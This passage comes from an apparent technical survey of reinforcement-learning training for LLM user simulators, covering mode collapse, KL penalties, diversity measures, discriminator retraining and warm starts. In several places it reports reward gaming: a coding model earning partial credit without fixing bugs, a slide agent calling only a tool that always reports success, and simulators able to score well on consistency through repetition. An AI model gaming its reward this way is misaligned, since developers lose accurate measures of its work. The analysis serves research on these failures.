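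According to Verma, the model could not reach a correct fix and fell back on a short, safe output. The advantage formula doesn't fully support this explanation, because a four-token output earns 0 like any other failure, and an all-fail group favours no output over another. The few groups with a success probably drove the collapse. They supplied almost all the signal, so any feature their successes shared, relevant or not, could push the model a long way towards that feature. A simulator that passes 3% of the time would face the same risk if validity were its only reward.

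The developer then changed the setup over five further versions. Limits on how quickly entropy could fall and a KL penalty kept the model from collapsing immediately. Partial credit removed the all-zero groups and gave the first stable reward. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but its average reward stayed flat at about 0.18, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The model could earn partial credit without fixing the bug, for example by running commands, producing output or changing files. These results are from single runs reported by one developer, and the model may have been too small for the task.

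Gul and colleagues saw the same problem in a dialogue simulator they trained without a naturalness reward. The simulator had plenty of signal to learn from, and its coverage rose to 90.4%, but it produced fewer valid conversations than it had before reinforcement learning.

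## Collapse to stereotyped outputs

Verma's coding model collapsed in a run where nearly every group failed. A dialogue simulator can collapse even when most groups provide a training signal and the judge rates every reply fairly. If you ask a hundred people how much they can spend on a weekend away, you will get dozens of different answers, several of them useless. If one of those answers scores slightly better than the rest, training pushes the simulator towards giving it every time.

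### Why one reply takes over

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the simulator gives reply $y$ at some point in a conversation, and $r(y)$ the judge's score for that reply. The expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the replies. Moving one percentage point of probability from a reply that scores 0.60 to one that scores 0.61 raises the expected reward by 0.0001, whether the simulator already gives the better reply 2% of the time or 98%. The expected reward is therefore highest when the simulator always gives the highest-scoring reply. A perfectly accurate judge would not change this, because the expected reward does not depend on how often real people give each reply.

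Scoring more qualities doesn't remove the incentive to converge on one output. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents to negotiate, persuade and collaborate, using a reward that combines seven scores for each utterance, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship. They report that this reduces reward hacking. But the seven scores are combined into one number per utterance, so one utterance still scores highest.

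Several replies may tie for the top score, for example when a discriminator gives 1 to every reply it accepts. Any mix of them then has the same expected reward, but training still tends to favor one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial setting with three correct outputs and a number of wrong ones. The model initially preferred one of the correct outputs, so GRPO sampled and reinforced that output more often, and the probability eventually concentrated on it.

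Training can favor the more common of two replies even when the judge rates them equally. Suppose the simulator has one adjustable number, a logit, for each reply, and a higher logit makes the reply more likely. The expected update to a logit is proportional to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the reply's probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Say the simulator answers the assistant's question 60% of the time and asks one of its own 30% of the time, earning 1 for either, and fails the other 10% of the time, earning 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the logits for answering and asking rise in proportion to 0.06 and 0.03, and answering becomes more likely relative to asking.

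### How much the KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty works against this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check it, solve this equation for $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

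$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is a constant, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The penalty leaves some probability on every reply that the starting model could give, and the paper concludes that this prevents collapse. However, the remaining probability can be negligible, because the penalized optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of reply $a$ over reply $b$ by $\exp((r(a) - r(b))/\beta)$.

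| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by, for a reward gap of 0.01 | For a reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22,000 | about $10^{43}$ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Three of the simulator studies use a value of 0.001, at which a score difference far too small for any judge to measure reliably would almost entirely determine the outcome.

A simulator that has collapsed completely, so that it always gives the same reply $y$, has a divergence of $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from its starting model. If the starting model gave that reply one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 and the penalty at $\beta = 0.001$ is 0.014. One point from the judge adds 0.17 to Wang and colleagues' reward, so collapsing onto this reply would increase the total reward if it raised the judge's score by a tenth of a point.

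Real training runs stop well short of this optimum. The simulators that Gandhi and colleagues trained against a judge had not reached the maximum reward after 1,000 steps, though it may have been unreachable with that judge. UserLM-2.0 was trained for 156 steps, and clipping limited each one. The formula therefore shows which way training moves a simulator, but not where it ends up. Short runs probably protect these simulators more than such a small penalty does.

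*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the expected-reward objective creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an extreme case, a run with no KL penalty. The agent was trained to make slides by calling software tools, and it received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. The tool for reviewing slides always reported success, and the agent ended up calling only that tool.

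Meanwhile, its average reward rose from −0.93 early in the run to about −0.1 after 500 steps, which looked like steady learning. The developers had at first taken the reward's high variance at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety. An alarm on the model's entropy would have been a more direct check.

### Measuring variety

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to compare. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two messages, their Jaccard overlap is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. "From leeds, 200 max" and "leeds, about 200" share two of their five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4. Naous and colleagues used this index to score vocabulary across pairs drawn from 2,000 opening messages, with higher scores for more variety. UserLM-8b scored 94.55%, level with real users.

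However, those messages were about different tasks, so some of their words would have differed anyway. A simulator that opened every conversation with "I need help with…, could you provide…" could still score fairly well. Comparing several runs from the same task intent would be a stricter test, and the data are often available. Gul and colleagues, for example, simulated four conversations for each of their 2,000 intents.

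Messages can also differ in wording and still all do the same thing. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare behaviour instead. A language model describes what the user does in each conversation, covering the user's requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style and dialogue acts. A dialogue act is the function of a message, such as informing, requesting or agreeing. A second model turns each description into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors from real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster $c$, the two main measures are

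$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \text{backward KL} = \sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

Forward KL is high when the simulator rarely does things real users often do, while backward KL is high when the simulator often does things real users rarely do. An invented example with four kinds of behaviour shows the difference.

| | Real users | Narrow simulator | Inventive simulator |
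|---|---|---|---|
| Answers briefly | 50% | 90% | 35% |
| Asks a question back | 30% | 8% | 21% |
| Changes the subject | 19% | 1% | 13% |
| Writes a formal summary | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Forward KL | – | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Backward KL | – | 0.39 | 0.82 |

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) adds a simpler measure, the share of real users' clusters that contain at least one simulated conversation. It is called cluster coverage here to distinguish it from the coverage of a task intent. Cluster coverage shows what a simulator never does, but not what it overuses. Given enough conversations, both simulators in the example would score 100%, because one change of subject in 5,000 conversations counts as much as a thousand such changes.

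Mehri and colleagues checked that the clusters were meaningful to people by showing 15 annotators three descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another. The annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. When the team clustered the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because real and simulated conversations share topics and vocabulary. A developer who measures only the text could therefore miss a collapse in behaviour.

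The team tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. The table shows some of the results, with forward KL first and backward KL second. For reference, the top row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 / 0.025 | 0.016 / 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.260 / 0.256 | 0.482 / 0.471 |
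| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.261 / 0.265 | 0.482 / 0.489 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 0.435 / 0.427 | 0.598 / 0.610 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on user turns | 0.328 / 0.388 | 0.392 / 0.424 |
| HumanLM-Opinion, reinforcement learning | 0.268 / 0.257 | 0.514 / 0.519 |

On coding, even the best simulators are about ten times as far from real users as real users are from one another. The distance is usually similar in both directions, so simulators leave out common human behaviour and do things that people seldom do. UserLM-8b's results may be inflated because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

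HumanLM-Opinion, an 8-billion-parameter model, matches the best commercial models on coding, so reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a simulator narrower than a prompted assistant. But without figures for the same model before training, we can't tell how reinforcement learning affected its variety. Its conversations also almost never passed for human in Gul and colleagues' tests, so a simulator can apparently have a fairly realistic range of behaviour and still express it in implausible words.

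### Sameness from the starting model

Much of the sameness is there before reinforcement learning begins. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a pretrained model, one that has only learned to continue text, as a mixture of people:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next message, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is whatever the text leaves out about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and aims. A short conversation gives little information about $z$, so a pretrained model can continue it as any of many different speakers. Instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, trains it to speak in one consistent voice, so the speaker's personality hardly depends on the conversation.

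Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. A model that matches human speech should predict human messages about as well as its own. The pretrained models came close to this, but the instruction-tuned versions predicted their own messages very well and human messages much less well. Mehri and colleagues saw a similar difference in a preliminary test on writing tasks, where a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model came closer to real users than its post-trained version on all three measures.

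Yet developers often start reinforcement learning from instruction-tuned models. Gandhi and colleagues chose one because it followed their formatting instructions more reliably, and UserLM-2.0 also began as an instruction-tuned Llama model. Using several assistants as simulators may not add much variety either, since Mehri and colleagues found that most of their 24 simulators behaved alike.

### What reinforcement learning adds

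Few studies measure variety in the same simulator before and after reinforcement learning, but Gul and colleagues' results give a strong hint that it falls. They trained a separate classifier for each simulator to recognize its conversations. On average, the classifier for the warm-started model gave its conversations a 25% probability of being real. After reinforcement learning, the figure for UserLM-2.0 was 9%. By contrast, the share of text that Pangram, a general AI-text detector, classed as human rose from 51% to 59%.

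Reinforcement learning therefore made the simulator's text look more human to a detector that hadn't been trained on it, but easier to recognize for a classifier that had. A simulator that overuses one convincing style would produce this pattern, but so would one with a new quirk unrelated to variety, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Sampling settings can narrow the outputs further. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 during training and 0.4 for their Reddit test replies. Temperature $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$, so odds of 2 to 1 become 3.2 to 1 at a temperature of 0.6 and 5.7 to 1 at 0.4. Raising the temperature may therefore remove some of the apparent collapse in a finished simulator.

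### What persona prompts fail to undo

Giving each simulated user a different persona did not reliably restore variety in a test by Triaridis and colleagues. They gave five prompted models coding-related personas from PersonaHub, a large public collection. Forward KL rose slightly for all five, meaning that the simulators missed slightly more of what real users do, and cluster coverage fell for four.

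According to Kang and colleagues, a few traits leave almost everything about a person unspecified. For example, the description "a 34-year-old database engineer who enjoys climbing" does not indicate whether this person pastes error messages without a question or gives up after the second answer. An instruction-tuned model presumably fills such gaps with its default manner. Wang and colleagues cite similar findings by Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose agents converged on narrow patterns of behaviour despite distinct profiles.

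### What collapse looks like in dialogue

Collapse is often easiest to spot in the length of the outputs. Gul and colleagues trained a simulator against a frozen discriminator, then read its conversations and found that it had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns.

Templated behaviour is harder to notice because the words can still vary. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the real user changes the subject, as people often do with chatbots, but two large prompted models and three trained simulators all stay on the assistant's previous answer. Each reply is plausible on its own, but if a simulator never changes the subject, an assistant that trains with it gets no practice at following a user who does. Consistent with this example, Mehri and colleagues found that simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and what background they gave,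 but differed more in style and dialogue acts. In coding conversations, the simulators tended to leave out acts that real users perform.

Collapse can also affect temperament. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single exchange with a counsellor. The paper attributes this kind of failure partly to earlier training that makes assistants helpful and upbeat.

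Rewards can strengthen the same tendency. The *SOTOPIA-RL* reward gives each utterance credit for maintaining the relationship, and training begins by imitating conversations between GPT models. This may suit an agent that needs social skills, but in a simulator of angry customers it would probably make all of them more polite. Discarding tied groups could remove even more of the difficult customers.

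### Rewards for staying in character

Abdulhai and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, simulators that change too much. They trained simulated patients, students and chat partners to keep their personas, using three measures of consistency as rewards. For each measure, a judge model decides whether two pieces of text are consistent and returns 1 or 0.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the simulator's messages that fit its persona. Question-and-answer consistency asks questions about the persona and checks whether the conversation so far gives the same answers as the persona description. Line-to-line consistency compares each message with every earlier one:

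$$C = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(m_i, m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the simulator's $t$-th message, $T$ is the number of messages, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. Because of the minimum, contradicting any earlier message reduces the score for message $t$ to 0.

Repetition can satisfy all three formulas. Suppose a simulated patient says "crowds make me anxious, so I mostly stay at home" in every message. The sentence fits the persona, repeating it creates no contradictions, and it is the right answer to any question about crowds. None of the formulas contains a term for variety, within a conversation or between conversations.

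Vague messages also have an advantage, because the more a simulated patient reveals, the more likely it is to lose reward. Suppose each earlier message has a 2% chance of conflicting with a new, specific one. The tenth message then passes 83% of the time. If the message is so bland that the chance is only 0.1%, it passes 99% of the time.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, which is an achievement if the simulated patients still told coherent stories. That figure alone doesn't show whether they did, because it measures prompt-to-line consistency, and a repetitive patient would also score well. The researchers checked their measures against human annotations, which supports the measures as tests of consistency but not of variety. Comparing word overlap within and between conversations, before and after training, would settle the question with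 little effort.

Real users repeat themselves, so simulators should not be trained to eliminate repetition. In Gul and colleagues' data, real users repeated 38.8% of their sub-goals, and 33.3% of their messages only repeated things they had already said. UserLM-2.0 nearly matched both rates, at 39.0% and 33.0%, while the prompted assistants repeated themselves more. However, a simulator could match these averages by repeating itself in the same way in every conversation.

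### How retraining the discriminator penalizes overuse

A discriminator that the developer keeps retraining is an exception to the linearity argument. It still scores one conversation at a time, but the score depends on how often the simulator has recently produced that kind of conversation.

Suppose real users send a certain phrase with probability $p$ and the simulator sends it with probability $q$. Because the classifier sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, its training objective for the phrase is to maximize

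$$p \log D + q \log (1 - D)$$

where $D$ is the probability of "real" that it assigns. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If 5% of real users send the phrase and the simulator sends it 1% of the time, $D$ is 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the simulator gets the reward and learns to send the phrase more often. Once it sends the phrase 50% of the time, a retrained discriminator gives 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, and the reward is 0. A discriminator frozen earlier still gives 0.83, however often the simulator sends the phrase. With retraining, the simulator gets the reward for a phrase only while it uses the phrase less often than people do.

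This assumes an ideal classifier that bases its decision on one phrase. In real training, the reward stays fixed until the classifier is retrained, so the simulator can overshoot before a new classifier corrects it.

The older conversations in the classifier's training data can also cause the simulator to overcorrect. Suppose the simulator now uses the phrase in only 1% of conversations, but the phrase appears in 25% of the older half of the simulated conversations. The rate across both halves is 13%, which gives $D = 0.28$. The classifier keeps penalizing the phrase even though the simulator now uses it too rarely.

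The method also depends on what the classifier can detect. Because the classifier trains on only one real and one simulated conversation per task intent, it has little chance of detecting that the simulator always handles a particular task the same way. It should still be able to detect a phrase that the simulator overuses across many tasks.

### Sampling behaviour from real data

Another approach, Mine-Sample-Render by Triaridis and colleagues, samples the simulated user's attributes instead of letting the model choose how to behave. In the mining stage, a language model compares small batches of real conversations and lists how the users differ. It then merges the lists and records which attributes occur in each conversation. The sampling stage draws a combination of attributes at roughly the frequencies found in the data. In the rendering stage, a language model plays a user with those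 attributes.

A test with weather reports shows why the sampling has to happen outside the model. When asked for reports about particular cities, GPT models kept describing the typical weather, and their reports covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred. Putting all the source reports in the prompt raised coverage only to 24%, while using sampled attributes raised it to 68%.

For user simulation, the team mined 600 real coding conversations and produced a list of 84 attributes and a more detailed list of 465. They evaluated prompted simulators on 5,000 other conversations using Mehri and colleagues' method. Each cell gives cluster coverage, then forward KL.

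| Simulator | Prompt only | With a PersonaHub persona | With attributes from the list of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.5% / 0.57 | 40.1% / 0.60 | 56.5% / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% / 0.53 | 58.5% / 0.54 | 78.1% / 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% / 0.60 | 25.6% / 0.62 | 73.0% / 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40.2% / 0.59 | 35.7% / 0.60 | 78.2% / 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% / 0.59 | 42.2% / 0.59 | 77.8% / 0.30 |

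The sampled attributes improved all five models, four of them substantially. The list of 465 attributes worked about as well as the list of 84, so the benefit did not come mainly from added detail. Unlike personas, these attributes describe how people behave in this kind of conversation and match how often they behave that way.

The attributes and test conversations come from the same public chatbot data, so the method may transfer less well to other users. The evaluation also compares descriptions of behaviour, so it could miss a model that follows an instruction to be impatient but still writes like an assistant.

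All of these simulators were prompted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would remain after reinforcement learning. In principle, attribute sampling fits well with reinforcement learning. If every rollout in a group had the same sampled attributes, impatient users would be compared only with other impatient users. Even if the simulator settled on one reply for each combination of attributes, its replies would still vary because the sampler would keep supplying different combinations. The reward would have to check that the simulator followed its attributes, or training could teach it to ignore them and write the same high-scoring reply for every user.

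### Mixtures of people and of simulators

Kang and colleagues would keep the pretrained model and its mixture of speakers. To simulate a particular person, they give the model a short sample of that person's dialogue instead of a list of traits. However, pretrained models sometimes drift off the subject or lose track of what the person wanted.

One proposed remedy is a tandem model, in which a pretrained model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. In experiments on simulating people in dialogue, tandem models had the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity.

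The selecting model could also be biased toward one kind of message, but selection limits how much more likely that kind can become. If the pretrained model writes $N$ candidates, the chance that a given message is among them is at most $N$ times its original probability, so with eight candidates no message can become more than eight times as likely. By contrast, at the penalized optimum for $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.01 can multiply the odds by 22,000. The drawbacks of selection are that every message requires several candidates and that the two models together can't produce anything the pretrained model wouldn't write.

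Developers can also mix simulators. Mehri and colleagues found that two simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely together than either did alone. Suppose half of real users answer a question and half ask one back. If one simulator answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, using each for half of the conversations gives the right proportions. This works only if the simulators err in different directions, which is hard to arrange when most of them behave alike.

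### Rewarding diversity directly

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards both quality and diversity during training. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy on a single attempt was 3.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. The gain was larger for the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right, at 7.6 and 10.2 points.

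*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) waits until the model has learned to solve a problem, as shown by accuracy within a group reaching a set threshold. It then moves the problem to a separate form of training on the model's own less common solutions. It aims for different lines of reasoning, not just different wording of the same one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more basic change, dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. With that probability held fixed while the gradient is computed, the expected update is

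$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{r(y)}{\pi(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y r(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The sum on the right is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Training no longer favors a reply for being common, which removes the cause of the collapse.

The evidence for these three methods comes from reasoning problems and general theory, not from dialogue simulators. Applying them to simulators would raise a new problem, because a simulator has to match the variety that people show, whereas in mathematics more variety among correct solutions is nearly always good. In the earlier train example, the four replies scored 5, 2, 4 and 1. If probabilities were proportional to those scores, the simulator would produce the lowest-scoring reply, in which it takes over the assistant's role, one time in twelve. With a pass-or-fail reward, it would give every acceptable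 reply equally often, although real users strongly prefer some to others.

A diversity reward for simulators would therefore need to target how often people show each behaviour. It could give a higher reward for behaviour that the simulator shows less often than people do, and a lower one for behaviour that it shows too often. An ideal discriminator's output, $p/(p+q)$, already does this, provided that the developer keeps retraining the discriminator.

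## Warm starts before reinforcement learning

A warm start is supervised fine-tuning on real human turns, usually done before reinforcement learning. It raises the share of attempts that succeed, so fewer groups fail entirely. It also means that reinforcement learning starts with a simulator whose output is close to human text and covers a range of human behaviour, which later training may or may not preserve.

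### Turning chat logs into training examples

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on chatbot conversations from WildChat. After removing near-duplicates, they had 384,336 English conversations, which they split by user so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data. They then used GPT-4o to generate a task intent for each conversation, which is a general summary of what the user wanted.

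In the next step, the model learns to predict the human's messages from the intent and the conversation so far, rather than the assistant's replies as in ordinary assistant training. In one conversation, the user asks for eight topics for a cybersecurity workshop, then eight more, then what 1% of 40 million is, and finally a strategy for a company that sells to governments. This conversation yields five training examples, one for each message and a fifth in which the correct output is the marker that ends the conversation. The training set had about a million examples, and training took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

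Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. UserLM-8b scored 4.33 on the test conversations, so it typically gave a 23% probability to each token a real user typed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant of the same size, scored 21.40, which corresponds to 4.7%. UserLM-8b also stayed in the user's role more often than GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues had an assistant respond to a quiz question by saying it was unsure and asking the user for the answer. UserLM-8b, playing the user, avoided answering in 94% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

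UserLM-8b was trained from a pretrained model because that worked better than starting from an assistant model. On PRISM, whose conversations were not in the training data, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter assistant gave a perplexity of 27.25. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 with the task intent and 14.92 without it.

### Adding the reasoning behind a message

A simulator that reasons before it writes needs examples of reasoning, but chat logs contain only the messages. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read the context and the real reply, then write a short account of what could have led the person to write that reply. They fine-tuned the simulator to produce this account followed by the real reply, and kept separate data for reinforcement learning.

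Explaining a reply after seeing it may look like cheating, since the simulator has to reason before any reply exists. In principle, this does no harm. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ the real reply and $z$ the account. Then

$$p(y \mid x)\, q(z \mid x, y) = p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The left side describes how the data are made, where a person writes $y$ and a model then produces a given explanation of it with probability $q$. The right side describes how the simulator generates the reasoning first and then the reply. Because the two sides are equal, a simulator that learned the data perfectly would give each reply as often as people do.

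An assistant writes the accounts, and it may invent a careful motive for a message that someone typed without thinking. The simulated user could then become more deliberate than the real user.

### Mid-training on many kinds of behaviour

Chat logs show only how people talk to chatbots. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected a broader set of human behaviour from 62 public datasets, including Reddit threads, film dialogue and psychology experiments. They used these 21.4 million interactions (about 10 billion tokens) for mid-training, a large training stage between pretraining and task-specific training.

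Many of the sources have no information about who is speaking, so a model wrote a description of the speaker's role, goal and style. It used only the first 60% of the conversation so that the description could not reveal the ending. A small model trained without these descriptions had 13% higher perplexity on test data that included them.

| Model | Perplexity on all held-out human turns | On conversation datasets only |
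|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before mid-training | 12.54 | 14.23 |
| UserLM-8b | 8.38 | 11.62 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after mid-training | 7.35 | 11.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after mid-training | 4.95 | 7.62 |

The comparison favours the mid-trained models, because the test turns come from the same 62 datasets as their training data. Still, a model with 0.6 billion parameters came close to UserLM-8b on conversations. Mid-training alone also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 26.9 to 41.1 on 23 tasks that involve simulating or judging human behaviour.

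The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. Zhou and colleagues trained small models, each on one of five kinds of behaviour, such as conversation or role-play. When tested on a different kind, a model typically had 1.5 to 2.7 times the perplexity of the model trained on that kind. A warm start on chatbot logs may therefore give a simulator little of the behaviour it needs to play, say, a patient or a pupil.

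### The effect on all-fail groups

Gul and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both when prompted to act as a user and after a warm start on 167,625 WildChat conversations. The last row below is an estimate for groups of eight with validity as a pass-or-fail reward.

| | Prompted | After the warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the quality criteria | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Ends the conversation | 48.5% | 62.5% |
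| Coverage | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Passes as natural | 2.6% | 68.2% |
| Valid on all criteria | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Groups in which every attempt fails | about 97% | about 31% |

The 31% figure accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks. With the prompted model, a group would need about 575 conversations to have a 90% chance of including at least one valid conversation.

Most of the improvement comes from naturalness, and coverage doesn't improve. The naturalness gain matters even with a graded reward such as UserLM-2.0's, because the naturalness part of that reward is still pass or fail. At the prompted model's pass rate, all eight conversations would fail on naturalness in about 81% of groups, so the simulator would rarely learn which sounded more human. After the warm start, this would happen in under 1% of groups. These figures use the lenient evaluation criterion, and the discriminator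 used in training could produce more ties.

The warm start helps least on the longest tasks, where most groups would still fail entirely.

### Evidence from training without a warm start

The clearest evidence that skipping the warm start is harmful comes from assistants and tool-using agents, not simulators. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants in conversation with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip or working out what the user is thinking of. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept progress from stalling early and improved performance by over 100% on some tasks.

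Skipping the warm start can also make training collapse. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use software tools over several steps. The models earned a positive reward only if they completed the whole interaction. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model went straight into reinforcement learning, its reward dropped suddenly and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Its outputs had shrunk to a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by an end-of-message marker.

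The model could still use tools, since it performed fairly well when the team changed the format. Supervised fine-tuning on other tool-use data before reinforcement learning made training smooth. The second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still collapsed occasionally after fine-tuning, but only after reaching a much higher score.

Simulators might be less prone to this collapse because most of their output is free text, but they rely on one special marker to end the conversation.

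The evidence on simulators themselves is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used a warm start and got much better results than Gandhi and colleagues, who skipped it, but the two teams also used different judges, rewards and data. Sun and colleagues trained Ditto from an instruction-tuned model, and its scores rose on both user-simulation tasks, so a warm start on human turns may not be essential when the judge gives graded scores and written feedback. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same simulator with the same reward, with and without a warm start.

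### What the simulator copies from its data

A supervised simulator learns to stray from the user's intent partly because its training examples include messages unrelated to that intent. In the workshop conversation, the intent is to plan topics for a cybersecurity workshop, but two of the four messages are about something else, and the model is trained to predict those messages too. In Gul and colleagues' tests, 18.6% of the warm-started model's messages and 31.2% of UserLM-8b's conveyed no sub-goal, compared with 6.9% for real users.

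UserLM-8b also invents requirements. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations, it added demands at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o playing the user. Some were harmless, such as a name for a function, but others changed the task, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Naous and colleagues count these additions as realistic variety, and real users do make them, but in a benchmark they can change the problem the assistant has to solve.

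Supervised training does not always make a simulator wander. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on task-oriented dialogues made DAUS, a 2024 simulator, better at fulfilling the user's goals. Such dialogues presumably contain fewer detours than chatbot logs.

Ending a conversation at the right time is also difficult. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, fine-tuned a simulator on WildChat without giving it an intent or any other description of the user. Its conversations averaged 3.55 turns, while real ones averaged 4.31. Gul and colleagues' warm-started model often went on too long instead. On tasks with seven sub-goals, it ended only 33% of its conversations within the limit of six user messages.

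The choice of data determines which people the simulator can imitate. Gul and colleagues kept about 6% of the 3.2 million WildChat conversations after removing non-English ones, heavily templated ones and those with a single user message. The training data therefore excludes people who ask one question and leave. The team also removed every conversation that mentioned four characters from a video game, because one prolific user had written so many of them. Without that filter, the simulator could have learned to treat one person's hobby as common among users.

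Gul and colleagues also warn that a simulator trained on real messages may repeat private information from them. Their rewards do little to prevent this, because the programmed checks detect only copying from the intent or from earlier messages in the same conversation. A human message memorized in training could even earn a high naturalness score. The researchers suggest using privacy-aware training methods or realistic synthetic data.

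### Conversations with an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator learns how people responded to the assistants in its data, so it may behave wrongly with a different assistant. The problem gets worse if its description of the user comes from the complete conversation. Suppose a user becomes angry because the assistant keeps giving bad answers, and a model later labels that user "easily frustrated". A simulator trained with this label will tend to be angry with a good assistant too. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label reflects what the assistant did later in the conversation.

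In one example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items at random. One item sells 80% of the time when recommended and the other 20%, so half of the conversations end in a sale. A simulator conditioned on the outcome learns this 50% rate. If a new assistant always recommended the better-selling item, real users would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated sales rate would stay at 50%.

The team then trained simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. With an extremely brief new assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, but a simulator with a fixed label wrote 25.4. With a verbose one, the simulator wrote too little, at 8.8 words per message compared with 12.0 for real users. The errors also built up over a conversation. The variance in the simulated users' total word count was 1.76 times that of real users in conversations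 of two turns, and 7.19 times in those of six or more.

Two changes removed most of the error. Before writing each message, the simulator used the conversation so far to predict the user's current state, such as mood and immediate aim. It also received the assistant's system prompt. With both changes, simulated users wrote 11.8 words per message to the brief assistant, and the variance in long conversations was 1.07 times the real figure. Predicting the state alone reduced the variance to 1.44 times.

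Task intents can leak information in the same way. GPT-4o wrote the intents for UserLM-8b with the assistant's replies in its input. Gul and colleagues gave their intent-writing model only the user's messages, which removes the most direct leak, but later messages still react to what the assistant said. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily correct the mismatch. During that stage, UserLM-2.0 was trained with a single assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, and its discriminator could not check whether a message suited the assistant's last reply because that reply was not in its input.

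### How far training can move from the warm start

Gul and colleagues compared their rewards using the same warm-started model and the same KL weight of 0.001. The simulator kept its naturalness with a retrained discriminator but lost most of it with a frozen one, so the outcome depended mainly on the reward.

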